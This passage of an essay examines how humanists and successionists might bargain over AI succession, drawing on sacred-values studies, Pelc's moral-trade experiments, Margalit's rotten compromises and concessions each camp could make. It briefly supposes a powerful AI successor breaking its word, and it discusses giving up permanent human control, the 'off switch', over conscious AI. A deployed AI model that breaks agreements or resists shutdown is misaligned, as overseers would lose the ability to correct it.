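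Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis tried similar ideas on political leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas official, rejected the offer of money outright. He thought an Israeli apology would be an important start, but not enough while the refugees were still without their houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu was open to a Palestinian acknowledgement of Israel's right to exist, if changes to textbooks and borders showed it was sincere.

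In 2010 Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar pattern in Iran. A small but politically significant minority of the Iranians they surveyed treated nuclear energy as sacred. Both offers of economic rewards for giving it up and threats of economic punishment made this group angrier. The effect did not appear for nuclear weapons. The study extends the result to another country and to a value that had become sacred only recently, but it is not an independent replication, because three of the four people who ran the 2007 experiments also worked on it. All these studies measured feelings and predictions about hypothetical deals.

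If the pattern holds for human survival, the usual description of the bargain is about the worst one possible, because "Accept some danger to humanity and we will make you rich" adds a material benefit to a taboo trade-off. Increasing the offer, even to whole galaxies, would only make it more insulting.

The two camps may also respond to different kinds of offers. A successionist who wants the largest possible total of well-being has no sacred value in this sense, since she would give up anything for a large enough gain in well-being. She should respond well to an offer of galaxies and care little for symbolic gestures, while many humanists would do the opposite. Each side will tend to offer what it would like to receive, and the successionist's mistake will do more damage.

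### Would political opponents make a moral trade?

Most people haven't thought about AI succession long enough to treat either side's position as sacred. The closest evidence on how ordinary people react to moral trade comes from American party politics. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, circulated as an early draft in 2025, Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc tested trades like the one between Rebecca and Christopher, in which two opponents redirect their donations to a cause they both like.

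Pelc models a Democrat and a Republican with $100 each. Let *D* and *R* be the dollars they give to their own parties, with the rest going to public parks. Let *γ* measure how much the Democrat cares about party politics and *α* how much she values a dollar spent on parks. Her score is

*γ*(*D* − *R*) + *α*(200 − *D* − *R*).

| What they do | The Democrat's score |
|---|---|
| Both give to their parties | 0 |
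| Both give to parks | 200*α* |
| She gives to her party, he gives to parks | 100*γ* + 100*α* |
| She gives to parks, he gives to his party | 100*α* − 100*γ* |

If she cares more about a dollar for her party than about a dollar for parks, she does better by cheating, whether or not he keeps the deal. Pelc expected stronger partisans to be less willing to trade. In his formula, a stronger partisan is more tempted to cheat and would lose more if she is cheated, but a deal that both people keep is worth 200*α* to her however partisan she is. Pelc's other reason for his expectation is that a committed partisan may assume a randomly chosen opponent cares less than she does, so she would be giving up more.

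Pelc's first experiment, in spring 2024, involved 2,244 Americans. Each imagined meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite side, and chose whether both should give to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. Eighty-six per cent accepted when the donations were meant for political parties, and 73 per cent when they were meant for pro-life and pro-choice groups. In the second experiment, he tried to make the trade less attractive by recruiting 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the presidential campaign and replacing the charity with park conservation. About 83 per cent still agreed, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderate ones. The strength of the opponent's commitment made almost no difference.

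Pelc also asked the first group for their main reason to hesitate. In the party version, 27 per cent doubted that Taylor would keep the deal, 14 per cent thought people shouldn't make deals about moral or political beliefs, and 4 per cent felt they would be betraying their own side. In the abortion version, 12 per cent felt they would be betraying their own side.

Half the participants in the first experiment read a short explanation of logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes on one another's bills. Reading it made people less willing to engage in moral trade, though Pelc had expected it to make such trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among those who judge acts mainly by duties and rules, and absent among those who judge mainly by results. He suspects that the comparison provoked the kind of aversion that Tetlock studied. Anyone promoting a deal between humanists and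 successionists should probably avoid comparing it to vote trading in Congress.

These majorities are impressive, but the money was imaginary, so agreeing cost participants nothing. When Eric Neyman's team emailed about 2,000 real donors, five replied. Participants were also trading donations rather than the outcomes they cared about. Nobody asked a pro-choice voter to accept an abortion ban in her own state in return for something she wanted elsewhere, though that trade would be closer to what humanists fear. Approval was 13 points lower for trades about abortion than for trades about party politics, so it would probably be lower still for trades about the survival of the species.

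Pelc hoped that completing a trade would make opponents like each other more. The abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, another version of his paper, mentions evidence that trading may foster political tolerance. In the 2025 draft, the effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant.

His theory also implies that trades could become harder to make over time. Trades need side issues on which opponents don't clash, and polarisation removes these by aligning religion, science and taste with party. At present, humanists and successionists can be found in both American parties and disagree about plenty of other things. If attitudes to AI also split along party lines, the two groups would have fewer neutral causes to trade in.

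### Is survival a bargaining chip?

Many humanists would object that people have a right to live and shouldn't have to bargain for it. But a family that pays a ransom doesn't concede that the kidnapped person's life was for sale, and humanists could likewise agree to a bargain without conceding that right. A ransom does reward the kidnapper, though, and humanists may reasonably object to a treaty that rewards the other side in the same way.

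A better answer is to exclude human survival from the bargaining. Both camps would first recognise that no one may kill humans or drive them from their home, whatever else they agreed, and then bargain over distant territory, launch dates and inspections. In the earlier example with even odds, this would also increase the humanists' share. Humanists who risk losing everything end up with 3.1 per cent of all resources. If both camps accept that humans keep a thousandth whoever wins, and dispute only the rest, humanists' expected score without a deal rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the same Nash calculation gives them about 4.4 per cent.

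A strong enough successor could ignore recognition. But even if it broke its word, the humanists would never have agreed that their lives were negotiable.

### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), defends most compromises, including unjust ones made for the sake of peace. But he absolutely rules out "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat human beings as human. One of his examples is the deal over slavery in the US Constitution, which helped hold thirteen states together but gave the enslaved people it harmed no say in its terms.

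By this standard, giving successors the distant galaxies would not be rotten, and neither would Shiller's slow decline in population if people really chose it. A bargain would be rotten if it let successors keep humans alive in a reserve as exhibits, with no say over their own lives, or if it sacrificed one population of humans to save the others.

Margalit's definition concerns human beings, but a successionist could extend it to any mind that can suffer humiliation. That successionist would then have to reject a treaty that let humans do as they liked in the solar system, if they meant to own conscious digital minds there. Such a treaty would be uncomfortably similar to the compromise of 1787. Humanists who want to use Margalit's argument against a bad deal should expect successionists to use it too, and it seems they can rely on it only if they accept basic protection for digital minds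 on human territory.

### People outside the deal

The two camps don't include everybody. Some people think nobody should settle space, because more life would mean more suffering. Many religious believers think that neither humans nor machines own the heavens. Wild animals have an interest in what happens to Earth. Some of the galaxies may also be inhabited already, and dividing them would then repeat the mistake Russia and the United States made when they traded Alaska without the consent of the people who lived there.

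Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade a lot, since many trades will also please outsiders. He gives a similar answer to the worry that both parties might be wrong about morality. If there is a correct moral view, our own views probably cluster near it, so a change that improves the world by our standards will more often improve it by the correct view's standards too.

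Those replies are sensible for a market with thousands of small trades. They are much less reassuring for a single deal covering the reachable universe, where there are no other trades to offset a bad result. If both camps shared a mistake, for example about whether some kind of mind can suffer, trade would help them act on it more efficiently.

The signatories could leave part of the universe unassigned. If they reserved one galaxy in a hundred for unforeseen claims, then by the earlier figures successionists would lose about 1 per cent of their total and satiable humanists would lose almost nothing. Outsiders could also have a right to object before launches began. However, someone would have to decide which objections counted, and a group that wanted to prevent any settlement of space could use the right to delay it forever.

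### Does talking give recognition?

Some humanists would refuse even to meet successionists, because they think negotiating would turn a fringe opinion about ending humanity into one of two respectable positions. If Jan Kulveit is right that successionism spreads because it makes AI developers feel good about their work, giving successionists a seat at an international conference would make the view even more attractive.

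A treaty between the two camps could address part of this problem with a clause like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which provides that signing neither strengthens nor weakens any country's territorial claim. By 1959, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The clause would let a humanist sign without conceding anything about whether replacing humanity is a decent thing to want. It would protect her legal position, but would do less to stop the treaty from changing public opinion.

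Refusing to talk to successionists also has drawbacks. Those who work at AI companies can act on their beliefs even if no one recognizes their position, and humanists who won't speak to them are unlikely to learn what would persuade them to wait.

### What each camp could concede

As part of the Good Friday settlement, Irish voters removed their constitution's claim to Northern Ireland. The Republic had never governed the north, so it lost no land or money. Unionists had resented the claim for sixty years.

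Successionists could make a similar concession by renouncing human extinction as a goal, even a distant and voluntary one. They could also stop calling humans a bootloader for AI and accept that people don't have to justify their existence by being useful to the universe. These concessions would mean the most from people who had firmly held the opposite view.

Humanists could acknowledge that an artificial mind may matter as much as a person, and that being human does not entitle anyone to every galaxy. Some would find this easy, but it would be a sacrifice for someone who believes that only humans are made in God's image. Humanists could also give up any claim to permanent control over minds that turn out to be conscious. This would answer Richard Sutton's objection to the off switch without requiring anyone to give up the switch today.

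But essayists' words will reassure nobody if the people who run the data centres say something different, or if nobody believes those people, as Williams didn't believe Amodei. Each camp would want evidence of good faith that was hard to fake, as Netanyahu and Abu Marzouk did. Humanist governments could pass a law protecting conscious AIs before any existed to demand it. Successionists at an AI company could help write a limit on what they were allowed to build, and then work under it.
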